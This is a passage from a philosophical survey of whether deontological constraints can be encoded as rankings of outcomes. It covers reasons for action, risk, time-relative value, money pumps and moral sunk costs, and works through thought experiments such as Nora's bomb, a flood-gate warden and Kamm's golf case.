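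An earnest consequentializer might reply that an outcome includes its history, including the fact that the sixth person was safe. Muñoz answers that nobody produces the past, so anyone who appeals to it has already accepted a responsive reason. This seems a sound criticism of the idea that actions only produce things. But the past can also give us reasons to *prefer* one future to another, as when we hope that someone who once helped us will prosper. Portmore could say that responsive facts affect what we should do by affecting what we should prefer, though he would then need a different argument for putting preference first.

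Muñoz directs the argument only at the earnest project. A decision theorist who wants to represent the warden doesn't have to find consequentialism compelling. It is enough that killing and letting die are different outcomes and the warden can assign them different numbers.

### Acting for the right reason

Some critics deny that the encoded theory can even match the original theory's verdicts. Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, borrows Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for coffee but doesn't care about treating the barista fairly. Paying is right, and a virtuous customer would also pay. But for Aristotle, the gangster does not act justly, and for Kant, someone who pays only out of self-interest does not act as duty requires. Hurley argues that these are verdicts on the act and not just on the person's character. The gangster's payment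 differs from the virtuous customer's roughly as a lucky true belief differs from knowledge.

If the ranking ignores people's reasons for acting, it omits these verdicts. If it includes them, the best outcome is "the agent does the right act for the right reasons". Hurley thinks this restates Kant's or Aristotle's theory instead of providing a consequentialist alternative. On any moral theory, keeping a promise brings it about that one keeps it, but it doesn't follow that the value of this outcome is one's reason for keeping the promise.

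According to Hurley, Portmore avoids the problem by treating Kant's ethics as a theory of objective rightness, which gives the same verdict on the gangster's payment and the virtuous customer's. That is enough if we only want to know what to do. Whether it captures Kant's theory depends on whether "acts as duty requires" is one of the theory's verdicts, and Hurley has a good case that for Kant it is.

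The point about reasons creates a difficulty for an agent who uses the encoded theory to decide, though Hurley does not criticize the pragmatic project. Suppose the highest-ranked outcome is one in which the warden leaves the gate open out of respect for the person in the channel. A warden who leaves it open because the calculation favours doing so may not bring about that outcome.

### Risk as a different act

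These objections would arise even if we always knew what our acts would do. Tenenbaum, who applies constraints to intentional acts, raises another objection that is specific to risk. We can typically do something intentionally only if we know that we can do it. So an agent who doesn't know whether an act is in their power has different options from one who does, rather than the same options with probabilities attached.

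Suppose you promised your wife to do something but have forgotten what, and can't find out. You are slightly more likely to have promised to buy yogurt than anything else, though that is still not very likely. Buying yogurt then has the highest expected value in terms of promise-keeping. Tenenbaum denies that you ought to buy it for this reason, because you can no longer set out to keep the promise. You can buy yogurt in case that was the promise, or you can apologize, but these are different acts and different duties govern them.

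Likewise, a warden whose act might kill someone is deciding whether to endanger a person, and endangering has its own rules. For example, one may endanger someone's life only for a very significant good, but may impose trivial risks for small goods. Tenenbaum doubts that "endangering" just means exceeding some probability of harm. A poor driver who is also a terrible shot might be more likely to kill a man by driving him home than by firing at him from ten metres away, but only the shooting would count as endangering him.

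This approach handles the duty to find things out well. If you must not serve meat to vegetarian guests, you have to ask until you know whether your guest is vegetarian, and you can't escape the duty by not asking. By contrast, the warden whose disvalue for killing grew with the risk had a reason to refuse a free test.

Lazar replies that any theory must combine the stakes with the odds, as his theses of Ranking and Linear Discounting are meant to do. One of Tenenbaum's own examples shows how hard this is to avoid. You charge children to pet a llama that you know doesn't spit. Then you learn that llama saliva would leave the next child in agony for life. You should no longer let her pet it, although the llama is no more likely to spit than before. Tenenbaum suggests that because the stakes have risen, you may no longer *know* that it won't spit, so you would now be endangering the child.

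If so, what you know depends on both the stakes and the odds, and Tenenbaum has moved the task of combining them into the theory of knowledge. He could fairly reply that combining them need not involve multiplication. But the warden still has to decide whether saving twenty people justifies a 0.3 risk of killing one, and "a very significant good" doesn't settle this.

Tenenbaum thinks such precision is often inappropriate. Suppose three people are drowning in each of two bays, and you have a 0.98 chance of reaching the first group in time and a 0.97 chance of reaching the second. He finds it intuitive that you may toss a coin to give both groups a fair chance. Someone who counts only expected lives saved must go to the first group.

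Tenenbaum also thinks that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act is permissible. You may occasionally take your dog in the office lift, despite a tiny risk that it will break down while you are in it with a colleague who has a serious allergy. But if you become the lift operator, you may not bring the dog every day. If harming the colleague has a fixed disvalue and the benefits add up, a risk that is worth taking once is also worth taking a thousand times. Tenenbaum accepts that some mathematical function might reproduce all these verdicts, but he thinks that the more complicated the function is, the less likely it is to explain them.

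### Where new verdicts come from

A pragmatic consequentializer can accept much of this and still want help with the 0.3 risk. Whether the encoding helps depends on where its numbers come from. The Footian Procedure doesn't help, because it only derives a ranking from verdicts the theory already has.

Earnest consequentializers use what Portmore calls the Coherentist Procedure. They start with judgements about which acts are right and which outcomes people ought to prefer, then revise each in light of the other until they agree. The two kinds of judgement are partly independent. If Sergio can rescue only one of two groups, and your child is in the smaller one, you may think Sergio ought to save the larger group but that you ought to prefer him to save the smaller.

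Lazar encodes the verdicts for cases without uncertainty and then uses decision theory to extend them to cases with uncertainty. Let K be the disvalue of a killing, and suppose the warden's theory covers only cases where the killing is certain to happen. In those cases, one may kill one person to save more than fifty, but not to save fewer. If each life saved counts as 1, K must be 50. If closing the gate would save twenty people but carries a 0.3 risk of killing one, it scores 20 − 0.3 × 50 = 5, so the warden should close it, a verdict the original theory did not contain.

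The prediction also relies on the judgements that every life saved counts equally and that a killing is equally bad at every level of risk. If saving fifty people were worth only twenty-five times as much as saving one, K would be 25. The warden could then accept a risk of up to 0.2, instead of 0.1, to save five people, assuming those five still count as 1 each.

Suppose the warden now considers a choice with five lives at stake and is sure that 0.02 is the highest acceptable risk. Someone who reads utilities off verdicts will assign a disvalue of 5/0.02 = 250 to a killing that follows a 0.02 risk, and keep 50 for a certain killing. These numbers fit both verdicts but imply nothing about a 0.3 risk. Someone who judges independently that a killing is equally bad whether it was certain or only risked has to reconsider. Perhaps killing one person is wrong unless it saves more than 250, or perhaps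 the warden is too cautious about small risks.

A deontologist who thinks that killings are bad because they are wrong may not be able to judge how bad a killing is without first judging whether it was wrong. If a careful driver kills a pedestrian through bad luck, the accident is terrible, but few people would say the driver violated the constraint against killing. Similarly, if the warden runs a 0.3 risk of killing someone and does kill someone, how bad that is may depend on whether the warden was right to run the risk. We would then have to decide whether the act was right before we could assign a value to its outcome.

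## Violating a constraint now to commit fewer violations later

Many people want to add "now" to the description of an outcome, so that it is wrong for an agent to kill one person today to avoid killing two tomorrow. We can do this by making value relative to the time as well as to the agent, but the agent's ranking of outcomes may then change from one day to the next.

### Nora's bomb

Suppose Nora has planted a bomb that will kill two people tomorrow. She now regrets it, but she can stop the bomb only by killing an innocent person today. If each killing by Nora counts as a loss of 50, killing this person scores −50 and letting the bomb go off scores −100. Agent-relative value therefore requires Nora to kill one person to prevent herself from killing two, even though it forbids Hans to kill one person to prevent two killings by Jens and Franz.

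An agent who aims to minimize their own violations will violate a constraint now to commit fewer violations later, for example by breaking one promise today to keep two tomorrow. Portmore gives each agent this aim for promises in a 2011 passage that Nair quotes in *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*.

Deontologists disagree about such cases, as Côté (2021) notes in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, connects the disagreement to different explanations of constraints. Those who appeal to the agent's integrity or clean hands often say that agents should minimize their own violations, while those who appeal to the victim's dignity often say that nobody may be sacrificed for this purpose. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, rejects what she calls "mere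 agent-relativity", which would permit Nora to kill, and proposes a view relative to both the agent and the time. Steuwer, in *Constraints, You, and Your Victims*, argues that the relation between an agent and the agent's would-be victims can also explain why we may not minimize our own violations.

Nora's case resembles one of Judith Thomson's that Kamm (2013) discusses in *Who Turned the Trolley?*. A doctor has caused organ failure in five patients and can save them only by killing a healthy person for organs. If the five die, the doctor will have killed them. Thomson concluded that this doctor has no more right to kill than any other, because the choice is now between killing one person and letting five die. The same seems true of Nora. Planting the bomb gives her a stronger reason than anyone else to save the two, but it's hard to see why it should weaken an innocent stranger's claim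 not to be killed.

*Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability* (Schuessler 2020) denies that such conflicts arise for accountable people. If you could prevent yourself from torturing many people later only by torturing someone now, you could still refrain both now and later. If you are going to become psychotic and lose that ability, you will not be accountable for the later torture. This is a good answer when the agent can still freely choose whether to commit the later violations. But Nora has already planted the bomb, and she was accountable when she did, so she can no longer refrain from it.

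### Value relative to a time

Hammerton illustrates the alternatives with an example about promises. Sylvia has promised to do something for César now and something each for Asha and Beth next week. She finds that she can keep either her promise to César or the other two, but not all three. Hammerton compares four rules, each of which would forbid Sylvia to break a promise in order to prevent two other people from breaking theirs.

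| Rule | César's promise is due now, the others next week | All three promises are due now |
|---|---|---|
| Do not break promises | Both options are wrong | Both options are wrong |
| Do not break promises if you can keep them all | No verdict | No verdict |
| Minimize your own promise-breaking | Break the promise to César | Break the promise to César |
| At each moment, minimize your promise-breaking at that moment | Keep the promise to César | Break the promise to César |

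Hammerton finds the first two rules implausible because they give Sylvia no advice, even when all three promises are due now and breaking one seems clearly better than breaking two. Only the last two rules tell her to minimize something, so anyone writing the constraint into a ranking of outcomes will have to choose between them. We can write them like this:

- At every time *t*, each agent *x* must minimize [promise-breaking by *x*].
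- At every time *t*, each agent *x* must minimize [promise-breaking by *x* at *t*].

A rule is moment-relative if we can't state the part in brackets without mentioning *t*. Michael Smith and Jennie Louise have proposed moment-relative values, under which an agent may not use someone as a means of preventing the agent's own future violations.

Suppose a killing that Nora is committing now counts as a loss of 50, and every other death counts as a loss of 1, including deaths she causes at other times. Killing the innocent person today then scores −50, and letting her bomb kill two people scores −2, so she should not kill. She may kill today only to prevent more than fifty deaths, just as if a stranger had planted the bomb. Deontologists who appeal to the victim's dignity can accept this verdict without thinking that the present is special, because for them "now" marks the difference between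 violating the constraint and failing to prevent a violation.

We also have to decide when a killing happens. In Hammerton's example, Carlo changes his mind while throwing a grenade, too late to hold on to it. He can flick his wrist to send it left, killing one person, or right, killing two. In a variant meant to resemble Sylvia's choice, the one would die at once and the two after a few minutes' delay. If we date killings by when the victims die, the loss is 50 for killing the one and 2 for killing the two, so Carlo should kill the two. This is absurd, and it would exempt every bomb with a timer from the constraint. It is better to date a killing by the act that causes it. The losses are then 50 and 100, so Carlo should kill the one. Nora planted her bomb in the past, so the verdict in her case doesn't change.

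An example in Emet's *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* (2010) supports time-relative value. You have intentionally injured a patient, who will die without your help. Two other patients, whom someone else injured, will die if you help yours. If each killing by you counts as 50 whenever you commit it, you should save your own patient, because the other two deaths would count as only 2 in total. Emet finds it self-centred to think your own victim's death so much worse. If only present killings count as 50, you should save the other two.

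But treating your own victim like anyone else's also seems wrong. If you could save either your victim or one other person, you should presumably save your victim. Hammerton raises a similar problem about promises: the moment-relative rule gives Sylvia no reason to do an easy task today, even if she needs to do it to keep a promise next week. He proposes adding a rule that she must minimize her own promise-breaking overall, and giving the moment-relative rule lexical priority over it. We could also give Nora's killings at other times an intermediate disvalue, such as 10.

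But time can't explain all the limits on minimizing one's own killings. Kamm considers the driver of a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In her view, the driver may turn it onto a track where it will kill one person, but may not press a button that topples a man from a bridge into its path. All of these killings would happen in the present. If running over the five counts as a loss of 250 and turning the trolley as a loss of 50, toppling the man must count as a loss of more than 250. So the outcome must include how the driver kills, as well as who kills and when.

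Kamm also thinks that a driver who has been thrown from the trolley may turn it using a switch beside the track, even though the choice is then between killing one and letting five die. With our numbers, time-relative value forbids this, since the driver would lose 50 to prevent a loss of 5.

### Monday and Tuesday

Making value relative to a time, unlike making it relative to an agent, can reverse a person's preference between the same two options as time passes. On Monday, a warden learns that there will be a flood on Tuesday, when closing the gate will save five people and certainly kill one. On Monday the killing is still in the future, so she values closing the gate at 5 − 1 = 4. On Tuesday she values it at 5 − 50 = −45. Leaving the gate open is worth 0 on both days.

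On Monday she would therefore give up anything worth less than four lives to arrange for herself to close the gate, and on Tuesday she would give up anything worth less than forty-five to cancel the arrangement. If she gives up 1 each time, the gate stays open, as it would have anyway, and she has lost 2. A warden who foresees this won't give up anything for an arrangement she can cancel, but she would still do so for one she can't.

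No single utility function over these outcomes describes her on both days, because she ranks "five live and I kill one on Tuesday" above "five drown" on Monday and below it on Tuesday. We could divide the outcomes further, much as Howard distinguishes "I kill" from "Hans kills", so that "I am killing someone now" differs from "I will kill someone tomorrow". One function could then cover both days, but only because the two days would no longer share these outcomes. The warden would still make the same payments.

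An intermediate disvalue reduces the conflict but does not remove it. Let *k* be the disvalue of a killing that the agent commits at another time. The warden values closing the gate to save *n* people at *n* − *k* on Monday and *n* − 50 on Tuesday, so she changes her mind whenever *n* is between *k* and 50.

| *k* | Should Nora kill one person to stop her bomb? | Monday's value of closing the gate to save five | Numbers saved for which the warden changes her mind |
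|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No (−50 against −2) | 4 | 2 to 49 |
| 10 | No (−50 against −20) | −5 | 11 to 49 |
| 50 | Yes (−50 against −100) | −45 | None |

No value of *k* can both make Nora refuse and keep the warden from ever changing her mind, because the first requires 2*k* to be less than 50 and the second requires *k* to be 50.

Hammerton's lexical ordering handles the gate case better. On Monday no present violation is at stake, so the warden ranks outcomes by how many people she herself will kill, and she does not want to close the gate however many people that would save. But the conflict returns when one violation would prevent more of the agent's own violations. The day before César's promise is due, Sylvia wants to break one promise rather than two, so she hopes that she will break the promise to César, but the next day she keeps it.

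### Three replies

One could reply that arranging on Monday to kill someone on Tuesday violates the constraint on Monday. This is clearly right if the warden sets a timer on the gate, since she then does on Monday everything needed to kill the person. It is plausible in other cases too, because paying someone else to close the gate would be wrong, and it would be strange if she could avoid the constraint by paying herself instead. If arranging the killing counts as a loss of 50, she won't arrange it.

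But the reply doesn't affect what she should hope for or allow. Suppose a colleague offers on Monday to lock the controls, and without the lock there is a 0.1 chance that she will close the gate on Tuesday against her better judgement. On Monday that chance is worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to her, so she should decline the lock. On Tuesday, before acting, she would value the same chance at 0.1 × (−45) = −4.5. We could count failing to prevent one's own later killing as a present violation too, but then Nora violates the constraint by not stopping her bomb, and her two victims count as 100 again.

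Another reply is that a person's preferences need to be consistent only at a single time. The warden maximizes expected utility on Monday and again on Tuesday, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't require her preferences to stay the same. Two people with different aims may spend money undoing each other's work without either being irrational, and anyone who accepts agent-relative value already accepts such conflicts between people like Hans and Jens. Derek Parfit argued that a theory relative to persons should also be relative to times. In *Patient-Relativity in Morality*, Hammerton objects that rules can also be relative to the person acted on.

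This reply succeeds formally, but it fits badly with some of the reasons for having constraints. A promise binds people later because they are the same people who made it. If the warden may regard Tuesday's killing as someone else's, it is unclear why on Tuesday she should feel bound by a promise she made on Monday. A defender could coherently say that responsibility applies to the whole person and consistency only to the person at a time. But the warden would then have a separate utility function for each day, with no basis in either for choosing which to use when she makes plans.

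The remaining reply is to accept that Nora should kill. Côté argues that we have a duty to minimize our own rights violations, and that this duty follows from widely accepted requirements of consistency in choice. A disvalue of 50 at all times gives the warden the same preferences on both days. But it also means that Nora kills someone today, which agents who care more about their victims than their own records will find hard to justify. At least one other ranking also stays the same from day to day.

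### A ranking without "me" or "now"

Kieran Setiya argues in *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018) that when you should not harm one person in a way that will benefit others, you generally should not want anyone else to do so either. *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), a blog post, calls this argument convincing and points out that the resulting preference is agent-neutral. According to *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), on the same blog, Setiya's definition of consequentialism requires agent-neutrality and helps Setiya conclude that consequentialists need not kill one person to prevent more killings.

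Suppose that killing someone to benefit others counts as a loss of 50, whoever does it and whenever, and that any other death counts as a loss of 1. Nora didn't plant her bomb to benefit anyone, so killing to stop it scores −50 and letting it go off scores −2, which means she should refuse to kill. The warden values closing the gate at −45 on both days, and so does everyone else. This way of counting works much like Dougherty's ranking, in which the badness of a killing depends on what it prevents. It gives the same verdict on Nora as time-relative value, but without her values changing over time.

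Setiya's view has a different problem. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) describes five people who are each about to commit a murder, and a protagonist who may be able to prevent all five murders by killing a sixth person. Setiya's view must rank that one killing as worse than the five murders. If an ordinary murder has a badness of 10, a killing that prevents five murders must have a badness of more than 50. Everyone, including uninvolved people, should then hope that the protagonist does nothing and the five die.

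Cox and Hammerton (2021) argue in *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* that the account also misses some features of constraints. They hold that in one of their cases the agent's agent-neutral reason derives from an agent-relative one. If that is true of Nora, we should want her to refuse because she must not kill, and a ranking that does not refer to her puts the outcomes in the right order but omits the reason for that order.

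### A small risk today against a large one tomorrow

Nora might have a less drastic option. Suppose the bomb has a 0.5 chance of killing one person tomorrow, and she can disarm it today with a 0.05 chance of killing a passer-by.

| Disvalue of Nora's killings | Expected loss if she disarms the bomb | Expected loss if she leaves it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at any time | 2.5 | 25 | Disarm |
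| 50 now, 1 at other times | 2.5 | 0.5 | Leave it |
| 50 now, 10 at other times | 2.5 | 5 | Disarm |
| 50*p* now, where *p* is the risk; 1 at other times | 0.125 | 0.5 | Disarm |

It seems clear that Nora should disarm the bomb, so the second row is a serious problem for the simplest time-relative view. On that view, she treats the bomb as if a stranger had planted it, and with the warden's numbers she may take a risk of at most 0.01 to remove a 0.5 risk to one person. A growing disvalue avoids the problem by making small risks count for very little, but it also brings back the warden's reluctance to find things out.

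If present killings have a fixed disvalue of 50, Nora should disarm the bomb when 0.5*k* is greater than 2.5, which means *k* is above 5. She should refuse to kill one person for certain to save two if *k* is below 25. Any *k* between 5 and 25 gives both verdicts, which is some support for an intermediate value. Hammerton's lexical ordering can't give both if it applies to every risk of a present violation, because even a one in a million chance of killing the passer-by would then outweigh the certainty that the bomb will kill someone.

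Two wardens who have so far made the same choices also differ in this case: one counts a killing as a loss of 50, and the other counts a risk *p* of killing as a loss of 50*p*, whether or not anyone dies. Suppose Nora holds the second view, without any relativity to time. She incurred a loss of 25 when she planted the bomb, and disarming it won't undo that. Disarming it would save half a life on average but impose a new risk, which she counts as a loss of 2.5, so she should leave the bomb alone. Even if she could disarm it without endangering anyone, she would give up no more than half a life's worth to do so, whereas someone who counts the killing itself would give up as much as 25.

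This counts against attaching all the disvalue to the risk, since someone who has endangered another person ought to care a great deal whether that person dies. A defender could say that Nora imposes the risk again each day she leaves the bomb in place. But then leaving a bomb for a week would be about seven times as bad as leaving one for a day, even if both bombs were equally likely to kill.

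## Money pumps and outcomes that record the path taken

The warden who arranged a killing on Monday and cancelled it on Tuesday lost 2 because her ranking of the outcomes changed overnight. People whose preferences never change can also end up worse off if those preferences form a cycle, because they can be led to pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. Such a series is called a money pump, and its possibility is the best-known argument that preferences should be transitive. Moral permissions can seem to form a cycle too, but someone who acts on them may reply that they never return to where they started, because the final outcome includes everything they did on the way.

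### Maurice pays three times

Maurice prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. Suppose he would pay a fee of 1 to act on any of these preferences, and that he is due to spend the weekend at home. A travel agent makes him three offers:

1. Maurice swaps home for mountaineering and pays 1.
2. He swaps mountaineering for Rome and pays 1.
3. He swaps Rome for home and pays 1.

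Maurice is now staying home, as he would have been if he had refused every offer, and he has lost 3.

If he knows what is coming, he can avoid this by working backwards. He would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave him at home and 3 poorer. He would rather go mountaineering, so he accepts only the first offer. He then pays 1 for a trip he prefers to staying home, which is an ordinary purchase. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore requires a money-pump argument to show the agent paying for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance which choices they would face.

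*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) describes a money pump that works on people who look ahead. In Maurice's case, the travel agent first offers to let him stay home for a fee of 1. If he refuses, the agent offers him Rome for free, and if he refuses that too, mountaineering for free. Maurice knows that he would accept mountaineering if he reached the last offer. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, so he would accept Rome when it was offered. His first choice is therefore between Rome and staying home for a fee of 1. He prefers staying home even with the fee, so he pays it, although he could have stayed home for free by refusing every offer.

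The argument fails if staying home is cowardly whenever Maurice could have gone mountaineering. Suppose, as before, that staying home is worth 10 to him if it isn't cowardly and 0 if it is, and that Rome is worth 6 and mountaineering 4. Since the travel agent is willing to offer mountaineering, staying home is cowardly, and paying 1 to stay home is worth −1. Maurice therefore refuses to pay and accepts Rome. More generally, if nothing is left to chance, someone who looks ahead and maximizes a single, unchanging utility function over complete paths will never end up with an outcome that they rank below another they could have reached.

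### Golf, a rescue and an appointment

Lazar uses an example of Kamm's to argue that permissions aren't transitive. In it, you can save a drowning child only at great risk to yourself.

| Choice | What you may do |
|---|---|
| Play golf or attempt the rescue | Either |
| Attempt the rescue or keep an appointment | Either |
| Play golf or keep the appointment | Only keep the appointment |

If golf, the rescue and the appointment are all available, golf is wrong because you could keep the appointment, but the rescue is still permissible. If the appointment is unavailable, golf becomes permissible. This violates Brown's dominance condition, so no single ranking of the three options gives the right verdicts.

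Suppose you give up the appointment to attempt the rescue, which is permitted. On the way, you decide the rescue is too dangerous and head for the golf course instead, which is also permitted. A taxi driver then offers to get you to the appointment on time for a fee of 1. You must not play golf when you could keep the appointment, so you have to pay, and you end up at the appointment with 1 less than if you had gone there directly.

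Unlike Maurice, you didn't have to make these trades. You could permissibly have kept the appointment or carried out the rescue. A preference cycle gives someone a reason to make every trade, while these permissions only allow the trades. But that is still awkward for a moral theory, even before the taxi driver asks for any money. If each step is permissible, you may do in two steps what you must not do in one, which is to give up an appointment for a round of golf.

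Kamm's permissions therefore resemble gaps in someone's preferences more than a cycle. Suppose you have no preference between the appointment and the rescue, and taking 1 off the value of the appointment doesn't change this. You could then swap the appointment for the rescue, and the rescue for the appointment minus 1. Neither swap goes against your preferences, but after both you have lost 1 for nothing. Gustafsson thinks someone who knowingly makes both swaps is irrational, and uses cases like this to argue that preferences must be complete.

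### The tree with and without the path

If outcomes include only what you end up doing, your choices look like this:

```
Due at an appointment
├── keep it: appointment
└── set off for the rescue
    ├── carry it out: rescue
    └── turn back
        ├── play: golf
        └── take the taxi: appointment, 1 poorer
```

If they also include how you got there, the tree has the same shape but different outcomes:

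```
Due at an appointment
├── keep it: appointment kept
└── set off for the rescue
    ├── carry it out: child saved, promise broken for a good reason
    └── turn back
        ├── play: golf, promise broken for no good reason
        └── take the taxi: appointment kept, rescue abandoned, 1 poorer
```

In the second tree, playing golf involves breaking a promise for no good reason. You may play golf instead of attempting a dangerous rescue if nobody is expecting you, but it doesn't follow that you may do so after giving up an appointment. We can include the broken promise in the outcome without listing the options you had, because it is part of what happened.

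If you can foresee that you would turn back to play golf, the mistake is more plausibly in setting off at all, since golf with a broken promise is worse than keeping the appointment. A rule against turning back to play golf once you had set off seems far too harsh. If it was too late to keep the appointment, the rule would require you to risk your life because you had missed it. Someone who sincerely expects to attempt the rescue may set off, and if they lose their nerve, they owe an apology to whoever was waiting.

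Including the path in the outcomes removes the conflict between the permissions, but as with the aspirin, a single utility function still can't represent a permission to choose either option.

### The fee is still gone

The obvious objection is that anyone can use this defence. Herb, the investor whose preferences among shares also form a cycle, could start with Fiat shares, pay three fees to trade his way back to them, and then claim that "Fiat after three trades" is better than Fiat shares he never sold. Gustafsson's solution, which is close to Broome's, is to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

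On this rule, the path counts only if a rational person could care about it. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, whether one has been money-pumped or has kept to an earlier plan. Suppose Maurice has already traded home for mountaineering and mountaineering for Rome, and can now pay to get home back. His missed chance to stay home for free is a sunk cost, a loss he can no longer undo. If he prefers home to Rome despite the fee, Gustafsson thinks that completing the pump is no reason to refuse the trade.

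A further objection, which seems right, is that including the path in the outcome doesn't return the fee. If you take the taxi, you arrive at the appointment 1 poorer and have also abandoned a rescue. Including the path means that you are not back where you started, but if the path affects how good your situation is, it makes it worse. The path justifies the fees only if it adds something worth paying for. When Maurice can avoid cowardice by going to Rome, the trip is worth even a fee of 2. But a broken promise or an abandoned rescue along the path is a reason to avoid the series of trades.

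### Only what lies ahead

Gustafsson's arguments assume his Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether it is rational to choose an option never depends on parts of the decision tree that one can no longer reach. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online post, objects that this leaves agents with no memory. But under this assumption, a promise you broke this morning can still affect what you should do this afternoon, as long as having broken it is part of the outcomes you are now choosing between.

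Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, shows how much follows from a similar assumption, which decision theorists call consequentialism. *Consequentialism in Dynamic Games* explains it as evaluating an act only by the consequences it may have. Hammond applies this to whole decision trees. If two trees make the same consequences available, people should choose the same consequences in both. Hammond also requires that at any point in a tree, people choose as they would if the rest of the tree were the whole tree.

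Suppose a coin toss will decide who controls the flood gate. If it lands tails, a colleague takes over, and if it lands heads, the warden must choose whether to close the gate. The warden would leave it open if there were no toss, so by Hammond's requirement about the rest of the tree, the warden must also leave it open after heads. If the warden must instead give instructions before the toss, the available consequences are the same, so the instructions must also be to leave the gate open after heads. What happens after tails therefore makes no difference to the choice, which is essentially the independence axiom. Hammond also derives a complete and transitive preference ordering, and adding continuity gives expected utility theory.

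Mark Machina argued in 1989 that what can no longer happen may still matter. In an example that Gustafsson discusses, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. If only what lies ahead matters, it is hard to see why she doesn't toss the coin again.

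Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes. The coin toss then matters because it affects which outcomes the mother can still bring about. Machina and Gustafsson agree about what she may do but disagree about whether to count the toss as part of the outcome or as part of how she chooses.

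Putting the path in the outcome weakens Hammond's argument, though, because the more of the path we include, the fewer of the trees he needs are possible. Hammond still considers an unrestricted domain of finite decision trees in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), which he regards as an advance on his 1988 paper. But "golf, promise broken for no good reason" can't be an outcome in a tree where nobody made a promise. Gustafsson recognizes that outcomes containing information about the rest of the tree can appear only in certain trees. Savage's theory has the same problem with acts that nobody could perform.

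### Deaths already caused

Gustafsson's point about sunk costs is convincing when the only loss is a missed chance to keep something for free, but less so when someone has died. Even a risk that harmed nobody may matter later. For example, if a warden closes the gate and reopens it an hour later, the gate is back where it was, but the people in the channel have spent an hour in danger.

Lazar's *Anton's Game* (2016) concerns a moral choice that may recur indefinitely. Anton threatens to kill his victims unless you flip a coin. If it lands heads, they go free. If it lands tails, someone else dies and you face the same choice again. If you keep flipping until you get heads, the expected number of other deaths is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which adds up to one.

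Suppose that you may cause at most one death to save Anton's victims, and the first flip lands tails. If that limit covers all your flips together, you must not flip again, which Lazar calls "too severe". But if earlier deaths don't count at all, and you were right to flip the first time, you should flip again however many people have already died.

Lazar's *Moral Sunk Costs* (2018) compares these views in a similar case. A trolley is heading towards five people. If you pull a lever, the trolley may stop harmlessly, or it may kill someone on a loop of track and come round again. The Quota View allows only a fixed number of deaths for the sake of the five. On the Prospective View, which Jeff McMahan favours, only future costs and benefits matter.

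Suppose the trolley has already killed one person, but it has a 0.999 chance of stopping harmlessly next time. The Quota View forbids you to pull the lever, which seems absurd. McMahan's view gives the right answer here, but if the chance of stopping is only 0.5, it lets you keep pulling the lever no matter how long your bad luck continues.

Lazar instead proposes a Discount View, on which each death weakens the case for saving the five, but never below a certain minimum. Suppose saving them is worth 5 at first and 2 + 3 × (1/2)^*k* after *k* deaths, and each further death counts as a loss of 4. The last two columns show the expected utility of one more pull of the lever.

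| Deaths so far | Value of saving the five | If the risk of killing is 0.5 | If the risk of killing is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.99 |
| 1 | 3.5 | −0.25 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 2.75 | −0.63 | 2.74 |

When the risk is 0.5, you should pull the lever once and stop if someone dies. When it is 0.001, you should always try again, because saving the five is always worth at least 2.

The value has a minimum because it is always good for five people to live. It falls because part of your reason to save them comes from what you owe them, and Lazar argues that you owe them less after each attempt. His reasons are that they have already had a fair chance of survival, and that other people have died for them and they could never make up for many more such deaths. Lazar accepts that someone who thinks only well-being matters should ignore the earlier deaths.

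In one of Lazar's examples, five different people unexpectedly replace the original five on the track after the first death. You have made the same choices and caused the same death, but nobody has yet died to save these five, so Lazar thinks your duty to save them is as strong as it was at the start. The outcome therefore needs to include how many people have died to save this group, but it need not list everything you did or could have done.

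We can represent all three views as maximizing expected utility if the outcomes include the earlier deaths. Saving the five is always worth 5 on the Prospective View, but on the Quota View its value falls to 0 once you have used up the quota. Someone who follows any of these views with a single, unchanging utility function can make plans and keep to them. With the numbers in the table, you can decide before the first pull to stop after one death, and you will still agree with this decision if the death occurs. The warden whose values were relative to time could not count on still agreeing with an earlier decision.

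### A rule that looks back

History can also affect a person's choices without being part of the outcomes. Suppose you follow the rule "Never take an option that is worse than one you have already declined." If you decline the appointment, this rule forbids playing golf afterwards, even if we describe the outcome simply as "golf".

If your preferences have gaps but no cycles, and no outcome depends on chance, the rule never makes you act against a preference, and you never end up with something worse than an option you declined. Suppose you have declined X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because you prefer X to Y. This would force you to act against a preference only if you also preferred Y to Z. But if your preferences are transitive, you would then prefer X to both Y and Z, and if you had looked ahead, you would have seen this and chosen X.

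Gustafsson considers a similar approach, on which you keep to a plan unless you prefer to abandon it. He doubts that rationality requires this, because your reasons for adopting the plan may no longer apply. In Kamm's case, however, your reason not to skip the appointment to play golf still applies after you set off for the rescue, since someone is expecting you.

The rule is less attractive when preferences form a cycle. Suppose Maurice has refused to pay to stay home and has declined Rome, and can now go mountaineering or stay home for free. He prefers mountaineering to staying home, but the rule forbids it because he declined Rome, which he prefers to mountaineering. So he must stay home, which saves his money but is the option he likes less. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because a preference between fully described outcomes already takes into account everything Maurice cares about.

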